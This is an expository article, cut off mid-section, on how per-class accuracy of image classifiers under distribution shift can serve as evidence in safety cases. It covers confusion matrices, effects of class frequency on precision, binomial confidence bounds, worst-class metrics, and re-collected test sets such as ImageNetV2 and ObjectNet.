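# Per-class performance of image classifiers under distribution shift and its use in safety arguments

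## Classes, distribution shift and safety cases

An image classifier is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one name from a fixed list. The names are its classes and the list is its label set. Developers usually summarize a classifier's quality as the share of test images it labels correctly. A classifier that scores well on this measure can still fail badly on one or two classes, particularly when the images it receives in use differ from those its developers worked with. This difference is called distribution shift. Source data come from the development conditions, and target data come from the shifted conditions.

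Engineers who put image classifiers into cars or medical devices have to claim more than that the classifier is usually right. Many of them write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Per-class accuracy under distribution shift can serve as evidence in a safety case, but how much it supports the argument is not obvious, partly because the figures are hard to interpret.

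### Rows and columns

An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Designers can add an abstention rule, which withholds the output when the top score is low. Without such a rule, the classifier always outputs a class from its label set, even when the image shows none of those classes.

In this fictional example, a road-sign classifier has four classes: stop, give way, speed limit 30 and speed limit 80. Its developers test it on 100 photographs of each sign taken in snow.

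| True sign | Read as stop | Read as give way | Read as 30 | Read as 80 | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Give way | 4 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Limit 30 | 2 | 0 | 60 | 38 | 60% |
| Limit 80 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 | 97% |
| **Precision** | 99/105 = 94% | 96/97 = 99% | 60/63 = 95% | 97/135 = 72% | |

The counts form a confusion matrix, with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Some papers swap the rows and columns, as Opitz (2024) does in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, so comparing matrices across papers requires checking their orientation.

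Per-class accuracy, which most of the literature calls recall, is the share of images truly belonging to a class that the classifier assigns to that class. It is calculated from a row of the confusion matrix. Precision is calculated from a column, and is the share of images assigned to a class that truly belong to it. In Opitz's notation, recall estimates the probability of answer *i* given true class *i*, and precision estimates the probability of true class *i* given answer *i*. The two are easy to confuse. An engineer who wants to know how often the car misses a 30 sign needs recall. When a car has just sped up because the classifier answered "80", precision is more relevant to its passenger. Only 97 of the 135 "80" answers are right, even though the classifier recognises 97% of true 80 signs.

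There are also two averages in common use. Plain accuracy divides all the correct answers by all the images. The class-balanced average, or macro recall, is the mean of the per-class accuracies with equal weight for each class. Because the snow test has 100 images of every sign, both come to 88%, a respectable number that is quite compatible with two in five of the 30 signs going wrong. (The lowest figure in the last column, 60%, is the worst-class accuracy.)

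The class-balanced average and the average over all images can differ when some classes are more common than others. The class-balanced average is the chance of a right answer on a random image from a randomly chosen class. Opitz proves that it stays the same if the class frequencies change but the pattern of errors within each class does not. This makes it useful for comparing models across datasets. But it gives every type of road sign equal weight, although some signs are more common than others on real roads.

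### What class frequency does to precision

A second route, in the same snow, might have 900 signs of 30, 100 signs of 80 and no others. If the same classifier's per-class accuracies hold exactly there, then of the 900 signs of 30 it labels 540 correctly, 342 as 80 and 18 as stop. Of the 100 signs of 80, it labels 97 correctly and 3 as 30. It therefore answers "80" 439 times and is right 97 times, so the precision of "80" falls from 72% to 22% even though no per-class accuracy has changed. Plain accuracy drops to 64%. If the route instead has 100 signs of 30 and 900 of 80, the precision of "80" is 96% and plain accuracy is 93%.

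A short formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, covers all these cases. Write π for the share of images that belong to the class of interest, TPR (true-positive rate) for its per-class accuracy, and FPR (false-positive rate) for the share of all other images that the classifier wrongly assigns to it. Then:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

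For "80" on the route, π is 0.1, TPR is 0.97 and FPR is 0.38, so precision is 0.097/0.439, or 22%. When a class is rare, 1 − π is close to one, so even a modest false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives. With more than two classes, the false-positive rate also depends on the mix of the other classes. In the snow test it was 38 in 300, or about 13%, because the classifier never read a stop or give-way sign as 80. On the route it is 38%, because all the signs other than 80s are 30s, the only signs the classifier confuses with 80.

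The effect is large in real systems too. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, when AI-generated images make up 1% of the stream, a single detector reaches a precision of 57%, but an ensemble of several detectors reaches only 13% because its false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The same problem arises in medicine when a disease is rare. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, ran a competition to find early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus and scored the entries at a ratio of 100 normal images to one abnormal. Several of the eleven teams' final methods separated the two classes well overall, but most had low precision when set to catch 90% of the abnormal images. At this ratio, even a detector that is right on 90% of each class, and so has a class-balanced average of 90%, raises ten false alarms for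 every 0.9 true ones, a precision of about 8%.

The Internal Waves Service screens radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites for waves that travel beneath the sea surface, and passes its detections to experts for checking. Its developers trained and tested the old model on equal numbers of scenes with and without waves, but in operation only about one scene in twenty contains a wave. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's precision was 0.794 on the balanced test and 0.192 in operation. Because a classifier's confusion matrix depends on its decision threshold, raising the threshold for reporting a wave from 0.5 to 0.8 increased operational precision to 0.464 but reduced recall from 0.963 to 0.818.

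Pinelo and colleagues then built a better model and tested it properly, on a sealed test set with classes at their real frequency. Its precision was 0.996 on balanced data and 0.927 at a frequency of one wave in twenty. After deployment, precision was 0.794 and recall was 0.669, below the team's floor of 0.80. A change in class frequency alone would not have affected recall, so the live images must have differed in some other way. The team attributes the remaining gap to the model's weaker separation of the two classes on the live stream. Correcting for frequency did not work here because it requires per-class error rates to stay the same between testing and deployment.

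### Four kinds of change

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This definition is accurate but too broad to be very useful, because different changes cause errors in different parts of the confusion matrix.

Covariate shift changes the look of the images while the right answer for each image stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. This kind of shift can change every number in the matrix, including the per-class accuracies. Experimenters can study it with new photographs or with altered old ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls the unmodified photographs natural shifts and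 the altered ones, such as pictures with simulated snow or fog, synthetic shifts. It reports that success on synthetic shifts was at most weakly predictive of success on natural ones. For the road-sign test, summer photographs with simulated snow would therefore be weaker evidence than photographs taken in real snow.

In prior probability shift, called prevalence shift in medicine, class frequencies change but the images within each class look the same as before. This happens, for example, when a driver leaves a town where most speed limit signs are 30 for a road where most are 80. Per-class accuracy stays the same because it depends only on images of that class, but precision changes.

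Under concept shift, the meaning of a label can change. A car driven from France to Britain encounters nearly the same speed limit sign, a red ring around a 30, but the number now means miles per hour. If the class means "30 kilometres per hour", that label is now wrong even though the image is nearly the same. High accuracy on the source data does not protect against this error. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model because the change happens outside the learning procedure.

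Finally, a classifier may encounter an object that belongs to no class in its label set. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a vehicle developed for the European market. Such an object has no row in the confusion matrix, so it cannot lower any per-class accuracy. Unless the classifier abstains, however, it assigns the object to a known class, which lowers that class's precision. A developer could report excellent figures for all four road signs without having any information about how the classifier handles a fifth.

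Papers use the term "label shift" inconsistently. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses it as another name for a change in class frequencies, whereas Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with the arrival of a new class. Stating what has changed is safer than relying on the term.

Class frequencies and the appearance of images can change together. A car that climbs from a town to a mountain pass may meet snow and a new mix of signs within an hour. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method for telling the two kinds of change apart. The method identified frequency shifts correctly in 85% of cases on average with 500 test images, and in 95% with 1,000. When both image acquisition and class frequencies changed, it recognised the combination every time in one dataset but in only 77% and 79% of cases in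 two others, even with 1,000 images. Developers can therefore often work out which change has occurred if they have many images from the new conditions, but they may not have those images when deciding whether to release the system.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers wrote safety cases for other kinds of machinery long before neural networks needed them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a widely used definition, under which a safety case has to demonstrate safety for one particular use in one particular setting. A safety case for a classifier therefore applies only to the specified application and environment.

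A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, for instance that the sign reader will not cause the car to speed dangerously on snowy roads in a certain region. Evidence includes test results, records of how the developers collected the data, and analyses of past failures. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, with its assumptions stated. The snow matrix is evidence, not a claim about roads, so two engineers could accept every number in it and still disagree about whether the car should drive.

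In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft did not prescribe a single performance metric, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers therefore have to argue that their evidence is good enough, rather than just report that they passed a set threshold.

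For vehicles, the specified environment is called the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The definition in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A manufacturer that considered 60% on snowy 30 signs too low could exclude snow from the domain. The poor result would then fall outside the claim, but the car would need a reliable way to detect when it starts snowing.

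A classifier may not have learned every condition in the domain its manufacturer specifies. Hodge and colleagues point out that a rare European sign with only a few training images is within the domain of a European car, but the car's classifier may not have learned it. A list of permitted conditions also doesn't specify how often each one occurs. The operational profile gives the frequencies of classes and conditions in use. The fall in precision from 72% to 22% came from a change in this profile alone, as snow and both speed limits were within the domain both times.

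### The inference in question

It is now possible to state the reasoning that a safety case built on per-class results relies on:

Premise: On tests under shifted conditions, the classifier scored well on every class.

Conclusion: In use, a dangerous misclassification is unlikely.

The conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. A score from 100 photographs is only an estimate of the true rate. The snow in the test also has to resemble the snow on the road, and unfamiliar signs have to be rare or harmless. The confusion matrix also doesn't show which errors are dangerous. In the confusion matrix, a 30 read as 80 and an 80 read as 30 each count as one error, although the first may cause a crash and the second will more often cause annoyance. How much harm a misreading does also depends on the rest of the car, since a stored map of speed limits might catch it.

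Suppose further training fixes the weak class, so that the classifier reads 97 of the 100 "30" signs correctly and the other 3 as "80", while the rest of the matrix stays the same. Every class now scores at least 96% in snow, which most people would consider good. On the route with 900 "30" signs and 100 "80" signs, the car would still read 27 of the "30" signs as "80". Of all the signs it read as "80", 22% would be on roads where the limit is 30.

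## What a per-class score from a limited sample shows

The retrained sign reader got 97 of 100 snowy "30" signs right, but another 100 photographs from the same roads might have given 94 or 99. The test can therefore give only a range for the true rate, which is the share of all such signs that the sign reader would read correctly in use.

### An interval for each class

Suppose that every test photograph is an independent draw from the conditions of use, and that the true accuracy on a class is p. The number of right answers then follows the binomial distribution:

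P(x right out of n) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x images out of n. In 1934 the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson used this formula to turn a score into a range for p, now known as the exact interval. For 60 right out of 100, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the accuracy at which a classifier would score 60 or more with a probability of only 2.5%:

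sum over k from 60 to 100 of C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k) = 0.025, so p = 49.7%

The upper limit is the accuracy at which it would score 60 or fewer with a probability of 2.5%:

sum over k from 0 to 60 of C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k) = 0.025, so p = 69.7%

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the solutions to these equations as quantiles of the beta distribution, which a spreadsheet can compute. Here, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(60, 41) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(61, 40).

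| True sign | Right out of 100 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 99 | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| Give way | 96 | 90.1% to 98.9% |
| Limit 30, before retraining | 60 | 49.7% to 69.7% |
| Limit 30, after retraining | 97 | 91.5% to 99.4% |
| Limit 80 | 97 | 91.5% to 99.4% |

The "30" class was clearly the weakest before retraining. The intervals for the other three signs overlap so much that the test provides little basis for ranking them.

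Many papers report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a shortcut based on the central limit theorem. For 99 right out of 100, this gives a range from 97% to 101%. For 100 out of 100, it gives a range of zero width, which implies that the true rate is certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the shortcut for samples smaller than a few hundred, which includes most single classes in most test sets. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is often wider than necessary, but in a safety argument an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

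### Bounds on rare errors

A safety engineer mostly wants to know how high the error rate could be, and has little use for the other end of the interval. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate q at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only 5%. The stop sign had one error in 100, so its bound solves

(1 − q)^100 + 100 × q × (1 − q)^99 = 0.05, which gives q = 4.7%

For the retrained "30" class, with three errors in 100, the upper bound on the error rate is 7.6%. At that rate, the classifier would misread up to 68 of the 900 "30" signs on the route, compared with 27 at the raw score of 97%.

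The equation is simpler when the test finds no errors at all. The chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − q)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier correctly labels all n sampled images of a class, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for that class is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is 5.8% for 50 images and 3.0% for 100, so a classifier with a perfect score on 50 images of a class may still fail on one in 18 images of that class.

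The same equation gives the number of images that a claim requires. To support an error rate below 1 in 10,000:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) = 29,956 images, all classified correctly

A sign reader with 43 classes needs about 30,000 images of each sign, or 1.29 million in all. Each of the 43 bounds still has its own chance of up to 5% of being too low, so about two of them could be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% among the bounds. Each gets 0.05/43, or about 0.00116, which keeps the chance that any of them is wrong to at most 5%. The requirement rises to ln(0.05/43)/ln(0.9999), which is 67,566 images per class and about 2.9 million in total.

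*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows that when a test covers many classes, the required sample per class grows only with the logarithm of the number of simultaneous bounds, so 43 classes need 2.3 times as many images each as a single class does, and 1,000 classes need 3.3 times as many. The distance between the true error rate and the target matters far more. *Available Guardrails* computes the chance that a system will pass such a test by putting the system's true error rate into the binomial formula. If a classifier errs on 1 image in 20,000, half the permitted rate, its chance of getting through 29,956 images without an error is (1 − 0.00005)^29,956, or 22%. If the plan allows one error, the test needs about 47,400 images and the chance of passing rises only to 31%.

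With 43 classes, the zero-error plan has almost no chance of succeeding. Even a classifier that errs on 1 image in 100,000, a tenth of the target rate, would make about 29 errors in 2.9 million images. A realistic plan has to allow some errors in each class, which requires even more images.

### Near-duplicates and the conditions of use

All these figures rest on the assumption that the images are independent draws from the conditions of use. For this reason, *Cross-validation failure* (2017), a paper on brain imaging, calls the binomial law a best case.

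Video easily violates the independence assumption. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 29,956 frames in under 17 minutes, so an engineer could record one "30" sign from a parked car and claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000. The frames are nearly identical, so a classifier that reads the first one correctly will probably read the rest correctly too, and the recording is evidence only about its performance on that sign at that time.

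Suppose a test uses 100 frames of ten signs, ten frames of each, and the classifier makes no errors. If the frames are fully independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3.0%. If the ten frames of a sign always succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent observations, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Most real cases lie in between. To estimate the effective sample size, survey statisticians divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the results of two images in the same cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 100 frames are equivalent to about 18 independent images, and the bound is roughly 15%. Adding frames of the same signs lowers the bound very little, so a better test would include more signs.

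A confidence interval for a per-class score does not include the error that comes from testing under the wrong conditions. A very large sample taken in light snow gives a precise score for light snow, but it does not measure how the classifier performs in heavy snow.

### The worst of many classes

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that much of the research on classifiers relies on, has 1,000 classes, and its standard test set has 50 images of each. Suppose that a classifier's true accuracy is exactly 90% on every one of them. The chance that a given class suffers 13 or more errors is

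sum over k from 13 to 50 of C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50 − k) = 0.0010

Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of labeling any image correctly, whatever its class, and is tested on 50 images from each of 1,000 classes. About one class will score 74% (37 out of 50) or lower, and about five will score 100%, since 0.9^50 is about 0.5%. A researcher who looked at the lowest class could probably find a plausible reason why its images are hard, even though all the classes are equally easy.

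Simulation can show how low the worst class is likely to score by chance alone, even when classes have different numbers of test images. Every class is given the same true accuracy, usually the classifier's overall accuracy. The simulation draws each class's number of correct answers from a binomial distribution, using that class's actual number of images, and records the lowest score. This is repeated several thousand times. In the example above, the lowest score would be 74% or less in about 63% of the runs, 70% or less in about 7%, and 68% or less in under 2%. A worst class at 74% would therefore be unremarkable, but one at 60% would be strong evidence that at least one class really is weaker.

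Classes rarely all have the same true accuracy, so a researcher also needs to estimate how much they differ beyond sampling noise. The variance of the observed scores is roughly the variance of the true accuracies plus the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of images per class. With 50 images per class and 90% accuracy, the sampling standard deviation is 4.2 points. If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, subtracting the variances (36 − 18) leaves a true standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so about half of the observed variance is sampling noise.

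*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found the same fault in measures of how unequally a model performs across groups of people. Many common measures omit this subtraction and so exaggerate the differences, especially when some groups are very small. Resampling the test data, a popular way to obtain intervals, does not fix the problem because it adds more sampling noise. Even the corrected estimate was too high on resampled data, and the resulting intervals often missed the true value.

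Noise also explains why the class that looks worst tends to improve on a fresh sample. A class can come last because it is hard, because of bad luck in the sample, or both, and the bad luck does not carry over to new images. In the example with equal classes, the one that scored 74% will score about 90% next time. If half of the variance in scores reflects real differences between classes, it will score roughly 82%, halfway back to 90%. So when someone retrains a model to help its worst class and tests it on new images, that class's score will tend to rise even if the retraining did nothing. A fair comparison requires testing the old model on the new images as well.

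When one class performs far worse than the rest, a small sample is enough to identify it, but not to estimate its error rate precisely. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of picking the true worst class and compares it with a million simulated draws. For models trained on few images of some classes, the worst classes had much higher error rates than the others, and the risk of picking the wrong one was very low even with small samples. The paper describes 16 images of a rare class as easy to obtain.

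CLIP, an OpenAI model, classifies an image by matching it to short texts. In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) found ten ImageNet classes on which one version of CLIP had 0% accuracy, although its overall accuracy was 64.1%. Chance cannot explain these scores, because a model with a true accuracy of 64% on a class would misclassify all of the class's 50 test images only about once in 10^22 tests.

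### What summary figures reveal and hide

Few people will read every row of a table with 1,000 classes, so researchers summarize. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single accuracy figure is not enough even for a fixed test set. It proposes a wide selection of worst-case metrics to report next to accuracy, some of which extend to superclasses, groups of related classes such as all speed limits. The metrics are easy to adopt because they need no new images, but any noise in the existing test set affects them too. The effect is strong because each metric takes a minimum, which noise distorts most.

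Worst-class accuracy is the easiest of these figures to understand, but it doesn't show how many other classes are nearly as bad, and on hard datasets it stops distinguishing between models. For one dataset, *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) used the mean of the ten lowest per-class accuracies instead, because the single lowest was usually close to zero.

Shao and colleagues also average the accuracy of the ten lowest classes for CLIP. When they replaced the bare class name with "a photo of a" followed by the name, overall accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.8% and the mean of the ten lowest classes rose from 0% to 3.2%. Combining many such phrases raised overall accuracy to 68.2%, but the mean of the ten lowest fell to 1.2%. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown this fall. But ten classes have only 500 test images between them, so the fall amounts to ten images, and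 the ten lowest classes may not be the same each time.

Low percentiles and averages over more classes are steadier than the worst-class score. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) reports the average over all classes, the average over the worst 20% and the worst class together, so readers can see whether a problem is isolated or widespread. The fifth percentile, the score that 5% of classes do not exceed, barely changes when one class scores low by chance. But it can miss severe failures, since 40 out of 1,000 classes could have an accuracy of zero without affecting it. It also needs to be compared with the value expected from chance alone. If 1,000 classes all had a true accuracy of 90% and were tested on 50 images each, the fifth percentile would be 82%.

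The harmonic mean takes in every class but gives low values great influence. For C classes with recalls r1 to rC it is

C / (1/r1 + 1/r2 + … + 1/rC)

The harmonic mean for the four signs in the original snow test is 4/(1/0.99 + 1/0.96 + 1/0.60 + 1/0.97), or 84%, compared with an ordinary mean of 88%. *No One Left Behind* (Du and Wu, 2023) gives the example of two recalls, 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary mean of 0.5 and a harmonic mean of 0.02.

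Du and Wu study long-tailed training sets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. Researchers usually sort the classes into three groups by number of training images and report the average accuracy for each group. Du and Wu object that this average can hide a class the model never gets right, and that the classes with few training images are not always the weak ones. They compared five methods on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Mean accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 51.2%, but every method had a lowest per-class recall between 2% and 5%. They then retrained the last layer of the best model with a loss function that favours a high geometric mean of the per-class recalls, and averaged its predictions with those of the old layer. The lowest recall rose from 5% to 15%, and mean accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.8%.

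With 100 test images per class, the exact intervals for those two lowest recalls are 1.6% to 11.3% and 8.6% to 23.5%, which overlap. Both recalls are also minima over 100 classes. The improvement is probably real, since the harmonic mean also rose, from 36.4% to 41.0%, but its size is uncertain.

Du and Wu's results on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, need more caution. The six existing methods all had a lowest recall of 0%, and retraining raised it to 2% in each of the three variants that Du and Wu tried. With 50 test images per class, 2% is a single image. Retraining also doubled the harmonic mean of the best existing model, from 21.8% to 43.7%, but two images out of 50,000 could account for most of that gain. One recall of zero makes a harmonic mean zero, so Du and Wu replaced zeros with 0.001, and each replaced zero adds 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals in the formula. That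 sum was about 4,590 for the unmodified model, and the classes with nonzero recall must account for at least 1,700 of it, so at most two of the 1,000 classes can have had a recall of zero. If there were two, and the model had classified one image correctly in each, its harmonic mean would have been 37%.

Du and Wu left out iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs, because it has 8,142 classes and only about three test images for each. They were right to do so, because even if every class had a true accuracy of 90%, about eight classes would score zero by chance.

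The weakness that Du and Wu described persists in newer work. *Confusion Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that accuracy on the worst classes is far below both overall accuracy and worst-class accuracy on the training data. Some gap between a minimum and an average is inevitable, so comparing the reported gap with the gap that chance alone produces in a simulation would make such reports easier to judge.

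Grouping classes into superclasses bases each score on more images, which reduces noise, but the score depends heavily on how the developer counts errors. In the original snow test, the two speed limits form a natural superclass. If only the exact sign counts as right, the superclass's accuracy is 157 out of 200, or 78.5%. If any speed limit counts as right for any other, the accuracy is 198 out of 200, or 99%, and the 38 "30" signs that the car read as "80" no longer count as errors.

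The worst class pair is the pair of true class and predicted class with the highest error rate. In the snow test this is "30" read as "80", at 38%, and the next highest is "give way" read as "stop", at 4%. This summary comes closest to identifying a hazard, but like the others it ignores how often a class occurs and how much harm an error does. It is also the most affected by chance, because the number of ordered pairs grows quickly with the number of classes, from 12 for four classes to 1,806 for 43 and 999,000 for 1,000. Most cells of a large confusion matrix are zero, and with 50 images in the row, a zero is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%.

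### What a per-class report should contain

A report should first give the counts behind each per-class score, because "60%" could mean 3 out of 5 or 600 out of 1,000. If several images show the same object or come from the same video, the report should also give the number of separate objects. Each score should have a 95% interval, and the report should state how it was calculated and whether the 95% applies to each class separately or to all classes jointly. The report should also include the full confusion matrix so that readers can calculate precision for their own class frequencies and look up the specific errors that concern them.

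The report should also describe how its developers gathered and selected the images, because selection can change the result more than sampling noise does. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) sorted the original ImageNet test images by the share of human annotators who had matched each one to its class. Average accuracy on images matched by 40% to 60% of annotators was about 10 to 15 points lower than on the whole set. The report should describe wrong and ambiguous labels too, because they limit how low the measured error rate can go.

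A report should disclose whether its authors chose the classes of interest before testing. An engineer who wrote down "30 read as 80" in advance can use the ordinary bound for that one error, but one who picked the most interesting of 43 rows after looking through them all needs the joint bound or fresh images. A developer with a single test set can use half of it to find the weak classes and the other half to measure them. A class with 100 images then has only 50 for the measurement, which raises the best bound it can reach from 3.0% to 5.8%.

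## Tests on newly collected photographs

More images taken under the same conditions cannot show how a classifier performs under different conditions, so researchers collect new photographs of classes it was trained to recognize and test it on them, usually without retraining it. Most of these studies focus on average performance, and fewer report much about individual classes. Some of the test sets have too few images per class to measure per-class performance.

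### ImageNetV2

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes ImageNetV2, an attempt to remake ImageNet's test set from scratch. The dataset's creators searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site where nearly all the original test images came from, mostly for pictures from the year after the original collection ended. They showed each candidate to at least ten paid annotators, who selected the images that matched the class. They then drew ten images per class, 10,000 in all, so that annotators had selected them about as often as the original images of the same class. Finally, they checked every image themselves.

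Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on the newly collected photographs. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Chance cannot explain the fall, because the 95% confidence interval for an average over 10,000 images extends at most about one point either way.

The size of the fall in accuracy depends heavily on how the images were chosen. The creators built three versions of the new test from the same pool of Flickr pictures, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version, 3.2 points lower on a version with images that at least 70% of annotators had selected, and 2.1 points higher on a version with the ten images per class that had the highest agreement among annotators.

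Agreement also varies between classes. Nearly all the annotators recognised African elephants, but many took the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, to mean fingernails. The creators matched the agreement rate separately for each class, which preserved these differences. If they had matched only the overall rate, the new nail images might have been easier than the old ones and the elephants harder, and a class's accuracy could have changed just because of the selection.

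ImageNetV2 is good evidence about average accuracy, but its ten images per class are too few to show which classes lost the most. A fall of 11 points is about one extra error in ten images. A class with 7 right out of 10 has an exact 95% interval from 35% to 93%. If every class had a true accuracy of 70%, about 11 of the 1,000 classes would still score 30% or less by chance, and about 28 would score 100%. Comparing with the original 50 images per class helps little, because even if a class's true accuracy stays at 75%, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points.

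The same researchers remade the test set of CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, with 2,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. Ships made up 8% of the new images instead of 10%, so they also tried a version with exactly 200 images per class. The weaker classifiers gained about 0.3 points on this version and the best classifier's drop did not change, which rules out class frequencies as the main cause of the fall in accuracy.

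### ObjectNet and the effect of cropping

Photographs posted online tend to show objects in their usual places and from their usual angles. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to remove this bias from their 2019 test set, *ObjectNet*. They paid workers to photograph objects at home and randomly assigned each picture one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An outline on the phone's screen showed how to hold or place the object. The workers saw no example photographs, so that they would not look for a typical chair or teapot.

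The workers sent in 95,824 images, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. They removed many because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The final set has 313 classes with about 160 images each, and 113 of the classes are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the scenes correctly about 95% of the time.

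A sample of 160 images per class is enough to tell strong classes from weak ones. ResNet-152, a widely used neural network from 2016, averaged 29% accuracy on the shared classes. It scored between 60% and 80% on classes such as plungers, safety pins and drills, and under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates. Sampling noise cannot explain this spread, since even a class with 8 of 160 images right (5%) has an exact confidence interval that ends at about 10%. These scores come from networks that are now at least eight years old, so they don't show how accurate current classifiers are.

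Barbu and colleagues also tried to measure how much each of the three controls mattered. For each class, they ranked the rooms from best to worst by accuracy, then averaged the ranked results over all classes. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. They argue that the results would be fairly uniform if the controls made no difference.

This argument omits the effect of ranking noisy scores. A class with 160 images has about 40 in each room. If its true accuracy is 29% in every room, each room's score has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of the four rooms will score about 15 points above the worst on average. This chance gap is smaller for classes with accuracy near zero, but it could still account for most of the reported room effect. For the three camera angles, the same calculation gives a chance gap of about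 10 points, out of the 15 reported. Choosing the best room on one set of images and measuring its accuracy on another would avoid this problem. The fall of 40 to 45 points is unaffected because it involves no ranking.

ImageNet photographs usually show one object, while many ObjectNet photographs show a cluttered room. If a classifier outputs "table" for a picture of a banana on a table, that output counts as an error even though the picture does contain a table. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which have between 55 and 284 images each. He then gave six classifiers only the contents of the boxes.

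Borji's scores on the boxes were 10 to 15 points higher than the full-image scores that Barbu and colleagues had reported, and 20 to 30 points higher than the full-image scores from his own code. His full-image scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not use test-time augmentation, which averages a classifier's answers over several altered copies of an image. The gain of 20 to 30 points is the better estimate of the effect of cropping, because both sets of scores came from the same code. The gain of 10 to 15 points is the part of the published fall that cropping recovers. Even on optimistic assumptions, Borji expects a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet to remain.

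The gain from using boxes varied widely between classes. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% on full images to 70.3% with boxes, which made them the second-easiest class. The low score on full images therefore mostly reflects what else was in the picture, rather than whether a classifier can recognise a banana. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every classifier, with or without boxes. Borji found that the safety-pin images usually showed a single pin held in someone's hand, at about the same distance from the camera.

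Borji also found some wrong labels, objects that people could identify only after a careful look, and groups of easily confused classes, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths. Such images limit how high a class can score, and they affect some classes more than others.

An engineer who wants to apply a result like this has to know what the classifier will receive in use. Many systems first run a detector, which finds objects and draws boxes around them, and then classify the contents of each box. Scores on full images would underestimate the performance of such a system. Borji's scores would overestimate it, because he drew the boxes by hand and a detector sometimes misses an object or cuts part of it off.

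### Neighbouring frames of a video

The smallest shift in these studies is between video frames a fraction of a second apart. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after. Four expert annotators removed mislabelled frames and those in which the object, the background or the sharpness had visibly changed. A person would see almost no difference between the remaining frames in each group.

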